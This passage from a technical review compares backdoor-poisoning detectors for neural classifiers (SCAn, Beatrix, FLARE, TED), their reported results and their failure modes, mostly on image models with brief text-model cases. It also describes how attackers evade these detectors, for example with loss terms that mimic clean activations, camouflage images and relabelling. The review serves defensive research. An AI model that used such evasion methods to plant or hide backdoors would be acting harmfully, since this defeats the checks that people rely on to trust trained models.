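The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers tried to use as little poison as each attack allowed. The sacrifice rates of Spectral Signatures suggest that ISSBA and WaNet needed much more poison than the input-aware attack. Still, SCAn and SPECTRE again removed most of the poison in every row. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE removed 98.3 percent of the input-aware attack's images, so its earlier result of zero does not mean it fails on that dataset in general.

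The standard deviations in this paper support the suspicion that some averages combine very different runs. Activation Clustering removed 65.6 percent of the blended attack's images on average, with a standard deviation of 46.4. Two runs at about 98 percent and one at zero would give those figures.

The input-aware attack's patterns may be reusable in these comparisons. The original attack relied on the cross-trigger rule to make them non-reusable, but a poison-only attacker doesn't control training, and Qi and colleagues list no cross-trigger images among their poisoned data.

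Results from two other detectors, STRIP and SentiNet, suggest that this is what happened. Both rely on a trigger still working outside its own image. SentiNet, for example, cuts out the region that decided the prediction and pastes it onto other images. In the larger comparison on CIFAR-10, STRIP detected 99.8 percent of the input-aware attack's images and SentiNet detected all of them, whereas STRIP had failed against Nguyen and Tran's version. The high elimination rates for this attack are therefore evidence about sample-specific triggers, but probably not about non-reusable ones.

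*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) applies an input-aware trigger to a quantum network. It reports a Spectral Signatures score of 0.101 for its attack on MNIST, compared with 0.122 for a clean reference sample and 0.205 for BadNets. By that score, the attack would be hard to detect. The experiment does not replicate the 2023 comparison, because quantum networks process images differently and the score covers only the simplest of the spectral tests. SPECTRE's results on ordinary networks show why a low score on such a test can be misleading.

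### Why WaNet separates in one study and overlaps in another

Qi and colleagues also made a poison-only version of WaNet. It needed more poisoned images than the other attacks to work, so they altered 2 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 images. In their plot of the latent representations, warped and clean images of the target class form visibly separate groups, whereas the two groups overlapped completely in Nguyen and Tran's earlier histograms. Three differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

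Nguyen and Tran have the attacker train the network, while Qi and colleagues have the victim train it with a standard procedure. Nothing in that procedure discourages the network from grouping the poisoned images separately.

The training data probably differed as well, because Nguyen and Tran added noise mode. Without it, their networks learned pixel-level traces of the warp, and this shortcut could plausibly also create a stronger shared signal in the activations.

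The studies also measured different things. Nguyen and Tran's histograms show each image's position along a single direction, the top singular vector. Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, which takes all directions into account and arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. However, t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, so the plot alone is weak evidence that a detector could separate them.

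The detection rates from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* are stronger evidence, and they show that the apparent separation depends on the measure used. On the same kind of poisoned data, SCAn removed 87.7 percent of the warped images and practically no clean ones, while Spectral Signatures removed a similar share of the warped images only by discarding 48.0 percent of the clean ones. The contrast was sharper on the traffic signs, where SCAn removed 93.1 percent of the warped images and 1.6 percent of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures removed 54.0 percent and 49.7 percent, hardly better than choosing images at random. In both cases, a researcher who looked only at the top singular vector would have seen considerable overlap between warped and clean images.

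SCAn may still find no signature in Nguyen and Tran's own networks. Training WaNet with and without noise mode and running SCAn on both networks would show how much noise mode contributes.

### Relying on separation

Qi and colleagues also showed that attacks designed to suppress latent separation can largely do so, even when the attacker can only poison the training data. The high elimination rates therefore apply to attackers who did not plan for these detectors.

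In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is not fundamentally different from an ordinary feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a classifier predict "tennis ball" even though nobody has tampered with the training data. A separate group in latent space may therefore consist of unusual but legitimate images rather than poison.

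A defender who relies on separation may therefore lose clean training images even when there is no attack. In Qi and colleagues' test on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, Spectral Signatures removed 15.0 percent of the images and SPECTRE removed 1.5 percent, because both methods always remove a quota. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none.

In a poison-only attack, the defender trains the network and can try to create a difference between poisoned and clean images. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* proposes a method called confusion training. The defender trains a network on the suspect data together with a few clean images that get new, wrong labels at every step. This disrupts the link between ordinary features and labels, but the link between trigger and target class remains because the added images carry no trigger. The defender then flags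 the training images that the network still classifies according to their labels. On CIFAR-10, the method found 100 percent of ISSBA's poisoned images, 99.8 percent of the input-aware attack's and 96.5 percent of WaNet's, with sacrifice rates of at most 1.4 percent. It relies on the network learning the trigger independently of the image's ordinary features, and it can't help someone who receives only a finished model.

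## Detecting sample-specific triggers from feature correlations: Beatrix

A defender who receives a finished model can examine its activations on the images it classifies, even without the training data to search for poison. Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced a detector for this situation, Beatrix, in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2023. Beatrix needs access to the model's activations and a few clean images per class, usually 30 in their tests. It can check each incoming image separately and can identify the target class once enough images have arrived.

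Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to detect sample-specific triggers. They argue that SCAn, which compares average activations, cannot handle these triggers, but in the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, SCAn removed most of the images poisoned with them.

### What averages miss

A convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one visual feature is present at each position in the image. Many networks average each channel over all positions just before the output layer, and detectors such as SCAn usually work with those averages.

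The averages do not show whether two features occur in the same place. Take a layer with two channels and only two positions. In one image the channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in another they are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Both channels average 0.5 in both images. Multiplying the channels position by position and adding the results gives their inner product, which does differ:

first image: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

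second image: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

A network that computes its output from the averages would give both images the same prediction. Triggered images and clean images of the target class also get the same prediction, so a detector cannot use the prediction to tell them apart.

The Gram matrix collects the inner products of all pairs of channels, including each channel with itself. If v holds the layer's activations, with a row for each channel and a column for each position, then

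G = v·vᵀ

Ma and colleagues also give a statistical reason to use the Gram matrix. For a random vector x with mean μ and covariance S, the expected value of x·xᵀ is μ·μᵀ + S, so two groups with the same mean can have different Gram matrices if their covariances differ. SCAn assumes the covariances are equal, so it tests only for a difference in means.

Beatrix also uses higher-order versions. For order p, it raises every activation to the power p, computes the inner products and takes the p-th root of each, which gives strong activations more weight. For example, a channel with the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and one with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 each have an inner product of 16 with themselves. At order 2, the results are 8 for the first and 16 for the second. In the tests, false positives stopped falling after the fourth order, so most experiments use orders 1 to 4.

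### Scoring a single image

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different pairs, counting each channel with itself, so four orders produce 525,312 numbers per image. Thirty clean images are far too few to estimate how all these numbers vary together. Beatrix therefore treats each number separately:

1. For each class, calculate the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of every number over the clean images.
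2. Set a normal range from 10 MADs below the median to 10 MADs above it.
3. Run the new image through the model and look up the ranges for the predicted class.
4. Give each number a deviation of 0 if it lies inside its range. Otherwise, divide its distance from the nearest limit by that limit.
5. Average the deviations to get the image's score.

Suppose an inner product has a median of 0.5 and a MAD of 0.02, so its range is 0.3 to 0.7. A value of 0.65 has a deviation of 0, and a value of 0 has a deviation of (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1.

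To set the alarm threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some clean images, calculates the ranges from the rest and scores the held-out images. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores should flag about 5 percent of clean images.

Medians and MADs change little when a few values are wrong. Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images in a class carried triggers. Eight images per class were enough to identify the target class.

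### Naming the target class

Some clean images in every class exceed the threshold, so a few flagged images are not enough to identify the target class. Beatrix splits the images of each predicted class into flagged and unflagged groups, then tests whether the two groups come from different distributions. The flagged images in a clean class are mostly unusual members of the same population, whereas many of those in the target class carry a trigger.

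The test builds on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures the similarity of two representations x and y with a kernel, exp(−β‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The result is 1.0 if the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them, and 0 if the similarity is 0.8 throughout. With this kernel, MMD responds to any difference between two distributions, including differences in shape. Beatrix uses a version of MMD with two penalty terms, which works better for small groups of unequal size.

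Beatrix then compares the values across classes with the same MAD-based index as Neural Cleanse, but with a threshold of e² (about 7.39) instead of 2. As with Neural Cleanse, no class stands out if the attacker targets all of them. In a test of this case, however, most of the values before scaling were still much larger than those of clean classes.

### Results against the input-aware attack and ISSBA

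Ma and colleagues ran the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, faces of 100 people and 100 classes of ImageNet, using Nguyen and Tran's code, including the cross-trigger rule. The attack succeeded at least 98.5 percent of the time. Images with a pattern made for another image were still classified correctly 81 to 96 percent of the time, so the triggers mostly worked only on their own images. Beatrix identified the target class on all four datasets.

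The Beatrix paper compares its detector with others on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet for the ISSBA attack. In the offline test, a detector processes a whole set of images and identifies the infected classes. In the online test, it checks images one by one, half of which carry triggers. The table gives recall (the share of infected classes or triggered images found), precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two).

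| Test | Beatrix: recall / precision / F1 (%) | SCAn: recall / precision / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, traffic signs, offline | 95.3 / 87.2 / 91.1 | 44.2 / 31.7 / 36.9 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10, offline | 100 / 83.3 / 90.9 | 40.0 / 57.1 / 47.1 |
| ISSBA, ImageNet, offline | 85.0 / 100 / 91.9 | 40.0 / 72.7 / 51.6 |
| Input-aware, traffic signs, online | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.8 | 83.3 / 68.7 / 75.3 |
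| Input-aware, CIFAR-10, online | 99.0 / 95.4 / 97.2 | 28.6 / 39.1 / 33.0 |
| ISSBA, ImageNet, online | 98.5 / 99.0 / 98.7 | 45.8 / 79.2 / 58.0 |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is an F1 score of 91.1 percent, against 36.9 percent for SCAn, the best earlier method that names the infected class. MNTD, which only decides whether a model has a backdoor, scored 69.4 percent on the same dataset, but its score is not comparable with SCAn's because F1 depends on how rare the infected cases are. The offline test used 43 models with 43 classes each, and only 43 of the 1,849 classes were infected, so flagging classes by coin toss would score about 4 percent. Half of MNTD's test models had a backdoor, so a coin toss there would score 50 percent.

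Beatrix rarely flagged clean classes in the offline tests. On traffic signs, it found 41 of 43 infected classes and wrongly flagged 6 of 1,806 clean ones, while SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found all 10 infected classes and wrongly flagged 2 of 90 clean ones. In the online test on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of clean images.

SCAn's online precision on CIFAR-10 was 39.1 percent, lower than the 50 percent that random flagging would achieve when half the images carry triggers. By these figures, SCAn flagged about 45 percent of the clean images and only 29 percent of the triggered ones. If the two groups simply overlapped, SCAn should have flagged both at the same rate, so something else probably went wrong. The paper does not explain the result.

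With fixed triggers, the two methods performed almost equally in the offline traffic sign test, where Beatrix scored 96.8 percent and SCAn scored 96.2 percent.

The ISSBA results confirm that clean and triggered ImageNet images have different activations, which Li and colleagues' test with Spectral Signatures did not settle. Beatrix compares each image with known clean ones, so it does not matter whether most of the target class is poisoned.

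Beatrix also detected 89.9 percent of WaNet's warped images, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, in CIFAR-10 models trained with Nguyen and Tran's published code. If those models used noise mode, as the original attack does, this shows that the histograms in the WaNet paper were "completely inseparable" because they plotted only a single direction in the activations.

### The normality test

SCAn and SPECTRE assume that the activations follow normal distributions. Ma and colleagues tested this assumption with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a normal distribution. About 60 percent of the features failed at the 95 percent confidence level, where only 5 percent of normal features would fail by chance. They conclude that the assumption does not hold for advanced attacks such as the input-aware attack.

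This is weak evidence that SCAn must fail on sample-specific triggers. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work which found that features in neural networks are often not normally distributed, so the assumption is probably also wrong for fixed triggers, where SCAn did well. The test also doesn't measure how much a small departure from normality matters. SCAn can still separate two non-normal groups if their means are far enough apart.

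A different experiment shows more clearly that assuming normal distributions made the target class harder to identify in the models tested. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test in Beatrix with a distance that relies on this assumption, the offline F1 score fell from 91.1 to 75.0 percent on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 90.9 to 15.4 percent, and the modified method found only 1 of 10 infected classes.

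### Why SCAn fails in one study and succeeds in another

Ma and colleagues also argue that SCAn should fail because the average activations of clean and triggered images differ too little and because it needs many triggered images. For a given difference in average activations, SCAn's statistic grows with the number of triggered images. With 1,000 clean images, 50 triggered ones raise it about 48 times as much as a single one. SCAn's inventors estimate that it needs roughly 50 triggered images to be reliable.

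Qi and colleagues' results contradict this prediction. With 150 poisoned images in the training set, SCAn removed most of them for both attacks. With 300, it removed 96.3 percent of them for the input-aware attack. Sample-specific triggers therefore do not always defeat SCAn.

For the input-aware attack, the most likely explanation is a difference in how the network was trained. Ma and colleagues used joint training with the cross-trigger rule in their experiments, although they describe an attacker who can poison the data but has no direct access to the model. Qi and colleagues only poisoned the data.

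Another experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how much correctly labelled triggered images can matter. They used a variant of the blended trigger in which each of 150 poisoned images carried a random half of the pattern. They then added other images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels:

| Correctly labelled triggered images | Removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR without a defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
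| 0 | 67.3 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 45.3 | 86.5 |
| 150 | 6.9 | 76.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 74.1 |

With the added images, the trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network also has to use the rest of the picture. Cross-trigger images may weaken the signature in a similar way, except that their patterns do not match the image, and the network can learn to recognise the mismatch. Running SCAn on input-aware models trained with and without the cross-trigger rule would measure the effect directly.

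This cannot explain the conflict over ISSBA, which has no cross-trigger images in either study. The studies' ISSBA tests differ in several other ways. Ma and colleagues used ImageNet, while Qi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. When Qi and colleagues tried ten classes of ImageNet, SCAn at its standard settings removed none of the poisoned images, even for fixed triggers. Qi and colleagues also used a lower alarm threshold. They cleaned every class with a SCAn index above e (about 2.72), while Ma and colleagues used e² (about 7.39) in their online test, so a class with an index of 5 would count as infected only under the first threshold.

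Judging images one by one is also harder for SCAn than cleaning a training set, where all the poisoned images are available at once. In the online test, SCAn took 13.6 seconds per image because it has to update its model of the class each time, while Beatrix took 35 microseconds. But the need to accumulate images is probably not the main cause of the conflict, because SCAn also did badly in the offline tests.

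### Both detectors on the same poisoned data

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SCAn and Beatrix on poisoned training sets, with 30 clean images per class and ten runs per setting. The table gives the elimination rate first and the sacrifice rate second.

| Attack and dataset | SCAn (%) | Beatrix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ISSBA, CIFAR-10 | 95.9 / 0 | 87.9 / 3.2 |
| ISSBA, CIFAR-100 | 99.6 / 0 | 6.3 / 3.3 |
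| ISSBA, Tiny ImageNet | 97.1 / 0 | 87.9 / 5.6 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 0 | 58.4 / 4.6 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.8 / 0 | 14.4 / 4.1 |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | 98.2 / 0 | 5.8 / 6.1 |

SCAn outperformed Beatrix in every row, the reverse of their ranking in the Beatrix paper. Yang and colleagues propose a rival detector, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses in existing ones, but no obvious reason to favour SCAn over Beatrix.

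The WaNet rows are also relevant to noise mode, because their training sets contained twice as many cover images as poisoned ones, the same ratio as in Nguyen and Tran's attack. Cover images normally have other warps and their correct labels. SCAn still removed at least 90 percent of the poisoned images, so such images do not always hide a backdoor from it. However, the comparison leaves out the input-aware attack, and the attacker never controls training. The results refute the claim that SCAn cannot handle sample-specific triggers, but the claim may still hold for a classifier trained jointly with its trigger generator.

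SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class for 7 of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, including a plain BadNets patch on 1 percent of the images. Averaged over all attacks, Beatrix removed more poison than SCAn on CIFAR-10 (81.2 vs. 40.0 percent) but less on CIFAR-100 (37.4 vs. 65.9 percent) and Tiny ImageNet (53.7 vs. 65.7 percent).

### Where Beatrix fails

Beatrix missed almost all of ISSBA's images on CIFAR-100, although SCAn's result shows that their activations contained a signature. Beatrix's wide normal ranges may be the reason. If a trigger shifts 100 independent numbers by 3 MADs each, they usually all stay within the limit of 10 MADs, and the image scores close to 0. But 3 MADs are about 2 standard deviations for normally distributed data, so the combined shift is √100 × 2, or about 20 standard deviations. A method that combines evidence across many numbers would detect that shift easily.

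The strength of the backdoor also matters for detection. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much a trigger changes the neurons most sensitive to it. Across several attacks and detectors on CIFAR-10, this change had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance. They therefore train the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small disturbances. In their tests, this increased the response of the backdoor neurons.

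Only a defender who controls training can do this, and it does not help against every attack. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it raised Beatrix's elimination rate from 6.3 to 71.2 percent for ISSBA on CIFAR-100 and from 5.8 to 51.0 percent for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, but lowered it from 96.2 to 72.8 percent for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10.

Other recent attacks evade Beatrix without sample-specific triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images belong to the target class. With 30 clean images per class, the index of the target class was 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, far below the threshold of 7.39. The poisoned images largely overlapped with clean ones instead of forming a second group.

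*ReVeil* (2025) hides a backdoor with camouflage images, which carry the trigger but have correct labels. At a low level of camouflage on CIFAR-10, Beatrix detected the backdoor with an index of 31.76, but detection became less effective as the attacker added more camouflage images. This fits the pattern in Qi and colleagues' experiment with correctly labelled images. Such images can also weaken the backdoor itself, so a lower index does not necessarily mean that Beatrix is missing a fully working backdoor.

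Beatrix has had mixed results outside image classification. Ma and colleagues detected 89.8 percent of the triggered texts for one language attack and 75.2 percent for another, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. *CatBack* (2025) reports an attack on tabular data for which the logarithm of the index was about −0.39 in most cases, below the detection threshold of 2. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found Beatrix ineffective for models that label every pixel of a picture. Such a model does not predict one class per image, so the experimenters grouped pictures by the class that covered the largest area. Grouping them this way makes each group more varied, which could widen the normal ranges.

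An attacker who controls training can also target Beatrix directly. Ma and colleagues added a term to the input-aware attack's loss that makes the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class. They varied its weight, λ, on CIFAR-10:

| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Detected at 5% false positives (%) | Detected at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
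| 0.05 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.1 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 69.5 | 85.1 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

At λ = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, Beatrix misses almost half of the triggered images, while the model's clean accuracy is only about 4 percentage points below that of the ordinary input-aware model. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe Beatrix's decline up to λ = 0.5 as slight, and they stress that the attack ruins the model at λ = 1. Evading Beatrix was much harder on the traffic signs, where λ = 0.5 left detection at 93.6 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 99.2 to 93.8 percent.

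## Signatures in earlier layers: FLARE

The detectors discussed so far mostly use activations near the output, where the network's predicted class is almost fixed, but a trigger's signature may be clearer in an earlier layer. FLARE, a method for removing poisoned images from a training set, collects evidence from all hidden layers. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), which checks images while the model is in use, tracks how an image's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

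### Attacks with many targets or none

Most of the attacks described so far were all-to-one, meaning the network assigns every triggered image to the same target class. In an all-to-all attack, such as the second version of WaNet, the target depends on the true class and is usually the next class on the list. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives the poisoned images random labels, and the network learns only to misclassify triggered images.

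Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that many methods for cleaning training data assume a network learns the link from trigger to target more easily than the normal features of a class. Some look for images that the network learns unusually fast, or where one small region determines the prediction. Others, including confusion training, look for predictions that stay the same when the image or the network is disturbed.

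To test the assumption, Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch (BadNets) and with WaNet's warp, each in all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted versions. In the all-to-one versions, the ASR rose towards 100 percent within the first ten passes through the data. In the other four cases, it stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and in the untargeted versions it was close to zero.

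The network may still develop an internal feature for the trigger early on, before its outputs show it. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class, so the ASR can hardly exceed clean accuracy. When the labels are random, even a network that detects the trigger perfectly can't predict them.

Hou and colleagues also measured the size of the image region responsible for a prediction. For an all-to-one patch, the region was concentrated around the trigger and had a size of 174, compared with 508 for a clean image. The sizes for the all-to-all patch, the untargeted patch and the all-to-all warp were between 513 and 559, slightly above the clean value. These measurements come from example images, so small differences mean little, but 174 is far below the rest.

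Attacks with many target classes are also harder to detect by examining one class at a time. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In an all-to-one attack, the poisoned images make up about 9 percent of the target class. In an all-to-all attack, they make up about 1 percent of every class, so no class stands out.

Hou and colleagues found that poisoned images separate from clean ones in different hidden layers depending on the attack. No single layer separated them across attacks, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't pick the right layer in advance.

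### How FLARE finds the poisoned images

FLARE assumes a poison-only attacker and a defender who controls training but has no images known to be clean. It uses a network trained on the suspect data and works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the feature maps (the channels' grids of activations) of all hidden layers.
2. Put all the feature maps on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, using the statistics that the network's batch normalisation layers store about each channel's usual values.
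3. Take one abnormally large or small value from each feature map and join these values into a single list for the image.
4. Compress the lists to fewer dimensions, which makes clustering faster.
5. Leave out features from the last few layers, with the number of layers depending on the data, and divide the whole dataset into two clusters.
6. Measure the stability of both clusters and remove the more stable one as poison.

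The second step matters because channels differ in their normal range. In a made-up example, one channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A value of 4 in the first channel is 4 standard deviations above the mean, while a value of 120 in the second is 1 standard deviation above. Without rescaling, the second channel would seem to deviate more, because its value is 20 above the mean and the first channel's is 2 above.

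Activation Clustering divides each class separately, but FLARE clusters all classes together. This keeps the 500 poisoned images of an all-to-all attack in one group instead of splitting them into ten groups of 50. However, the last layers separate classes, so two clusters based on those layers might be animals and vehicles. FLARE therefore leaves out the most class-specific layers so that clean images of all classes stay close together and the trigger becomes the main difference.

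Stability measures how long a cluster holds together as the standard for belonging to it gets stricter. Suppose the dataset first splits in two at a density of 2. If the clean cluster breaks into smaller groups at a density of 3 and the poisoned one at 9, their stabilities are

clean: 3 − 2 = 1

poisoned: 9 − 2 = 7

Hou and colleagues expect the poisoned cluster to be more stable because its images share features related to the trigger, while clean images vary in many ways. This rule doesn't need poisoned images to be the minority, as a comparison of cluster sizes does. For sample-specific triggers, it does require the network to turn the different pixel patterns into similar activations in some layer. The rule only ranks the two clusters. If a clean dataset is split in two, one half will also be more stable, so the ranking alone can't show that any images are poisoned.

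Hou and colleagues report that FLARE is effective against 22 attacks, including all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted ones. The tests include ISSBA, WaNet and the input-aware attack as well as fixed patches. In every test the attacker can't interfere with training, so the results don't apply to a classifier that the attacker trains jointly with a trigger generator, as in Nguyen and Tran's work.

### Following an image's neighbours

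Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study that harder case in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. They presented their detector, TED, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The defender has a finished model, access to all its layers and a small set of clean images, 20 per class for CIFAR-10.

For each incoming image, TED takes the class the model predicts and asks how close the image is to that class in each layer. It sorts all the clean reference images by their distance from the new image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A rank of 1 means that the closest reference image belongs to that class. In an invented example with five layers, the ranks might be:

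| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog with a trigger, classified as "cat" | 11 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 1 |

Both images end up next to a clean cat, so a detector that used only the rank in layer 5 could not tell them apart. But the triggered dog still has a dog's shapes and textures, so earlier layers place it among dogs, and the trigger moves it to the cats only later. The clean cat does not switch classes in this way.

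The first layer tells us little in this example, because early layers don't yet group images by class. With 200 reference images in random order, 20 of them cats, the nearest cat would have an average rank of

201 / 21 ≈ 9.6

so 8 and 11 are both unremarkable. The difference appears in the middle layers, where the clean cat has already joined its class and the dog is further from the cats than chance would predict.

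TED uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable. It then fits an outlier detector based on principal component analysis to the clean images' lists of ranks. The detector finds the main ways in which clean lists vary and flags new lists that don't fit. Mo and colleagues' default threshold rejects 5 percent of the clean images.

To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make triggered images produce activations similar to those of the target class in every layer. That is difficult if the picture must still look like a dog, but an attacker who controls training can also change how the earlier layers respond.

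### TED against sample-specific triggers

Mo and colleagues built a stronger version of the input-aware attack for their main test. They call it SSDT (source-specific and dynamic triggers). Each pattern works only on its own image, and only if that image belongs to one chosen source class. During training, the attacker also adds patterns to images from other classes and keeps their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 98.4 percent, clean accuracy was 93.7 percent, and the model still classified 93.4 percent of triggered images from other classes correctly.

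The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged. Images in the middle column carry a trigger but come from the wrong class, so the trigger has no effect.

| Dataset and detector | Working trigger (%) | Trigger without effect (%) | No trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TED | 100 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, Beatrix | 82.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, SCAn | 44.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TED | 100 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
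| CIFAR-10, Beatrix | 90.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAn | 36.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Traffic signs, TED | 100 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Traffic signs, Beatrix | 100 | 62.6 | 4.1 |
| Traffic signs, SCAn | 99.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

TED caught every working trigger. SCAn caught nearly everything on the traffic signs, and Beatrix caught at least 82.5 percent on every dataset, although it compares Gram matrices from a late layer. The table therefore only partly supports Mo and colleagues' conclusion that SSDT defeats detectors which rely on clean and triggered images being separable by distance. Beatrix's main weakness here was flagging triggers that had no effect. Mo and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the model classified the images correctly, but the flags might be useful to a defender who wants to know that somebody is trying out triggers.

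On the ordinary input-aware attack, TED had no clear advantage over Beatrix. TED detected 91.6 percent of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98.0 percent on the traffic signs, while Beatrix detected at least 99 percent on both. TED's alarms on CIFAR-10 were more often correct, with a precision of 99.3 percent. If half of the test images carried triggers, TED wrongly flagged about 0.6 percent of the clean ones and Beatrix about 4.8 percent, so much of the difference in detection rates may come from where each threshold was set. Beatrix's figures are identical to those in its own paper, which suggests that Mo and colleagues copied them instead of running both detectors on the same networks.

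For fixed patches, Mo and colleagues used a source-specific attack called TaCT, which SCAn's inventors had designed. When set to catch 99 percent of TaCT's triggered images on CIFAR-10, TED wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of clean images and SCAn wrongly flagged 0.5 percent. On the traffic signs, TED wrongly flagged 0.9 percent and SCAn 1.1 percent. TED's results cover the input-aware attack and its SSDT variant, but not ISSBA or WaNet.

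### Do more layers mean more false alarms?

A detector that examines many layers has many chances to find something odd in a clean image. Suppose it checked 17 layers separately, each with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and flagged an image if any layer looked abnormal. If the layers were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58 percent

of clean images. TED avoids this by judging the whole list of ranks at once, with a single threshold set on clean images. Its false alarm rate then depends on the threshold and not on the number of layers. Irrelevant layers could still do damage by adding noise that hides the triggered images.

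Mo and colleagues found little sign of such damage. They compared sets of layers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. For an attack that mixes features from different images, TED's AUC on a four-layer network was 0.74 with only the convolutional layers and 0.98 with the other layers added. On the much deeper ResNet-18, adding the other layers raised the AUC from 0.95 to 0.99, and for SSDT it made no difference. With a random selection of the convolutional layers, TED's accuracy was mostly above 90 percent.

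FLARE's results further support the objection. In one test, FLARE wrongly removed 20.15 percent of the clean images without its layer selection and 0.00 percent with it. The likely reason is that the last layers add differences between ordinary classes, which can look like a difference between clean and poisoned images. Repeated chances of error don't explain the result, because FLARE also makes one decision for all layers together. A detector's accuracy can therefore depend more on which layers it includes than on how many it includes.

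Even TED's controlled false-alarm rate may be too high in practice, because the standard threshold also rejects about 5 percent of normal images when the model has no backdoor. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, a defender would see about 50 false alarms for each real one. Mo and colleagues tried a stricter rule that flags only images more than four standard deviations from the mean. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of images on a clean model and still caught 92.4 percent of SSDT's triggered images on a backdoored one. TED did worse on a language model that classifies Twitter posts as toxic or harmless. It caught 92 to 95 percent of triggered texts but also flagged about 20 percent of clean ones.

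### Attackers who expect these detectors

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against Ada-Patch, a poison-only attack that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress latent separation. FLARE found 92.10 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05 percent of the clean ones, a good result against an attack that many detectors miss. However, Ada-Patch hides the poison from detectors that read the last hidden layer and doesn't target FLARE's own steps. An attacker who knew about the stability rule could try several unrelated triggers, so that the poisoned images no longer formed one compact cluster.

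Mo and colleagues designed attacks against TED. An attacker can't optimise the ranks directly, because a rank changes in jumps and gives no gradient. They therefore added three terms to the training loss, one at a time. The first pulls triggered images closer to images of the target class than to any others. The second pulls their final representations towards the centre of the target class, and the third makes their activations match those of clean target images in the first few layers. TED still caught all triggered images in each case, with an AUC of 0.99.

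These tests used only MNIST, where classes are easy to separate. The second and third terms also constrain only some of the layers. With the third, the triggered images still produced unusual activations in the middle layers, which the attack did not constrain. A term that made triggered images match clean target images in all layers at once would be a more demanding test.

Another attack changes the labels instead of the loss. The attacker relabels some clean images of the source class as the target class, so that triggered images resemble some clean images as they pass through the network. TED caught every triggered image until the attacker relabelled more than 20 percent. At 50 percent it caught only half, but the model's accuracy on the target class also fell to about 50 percent, which a defender would notice.

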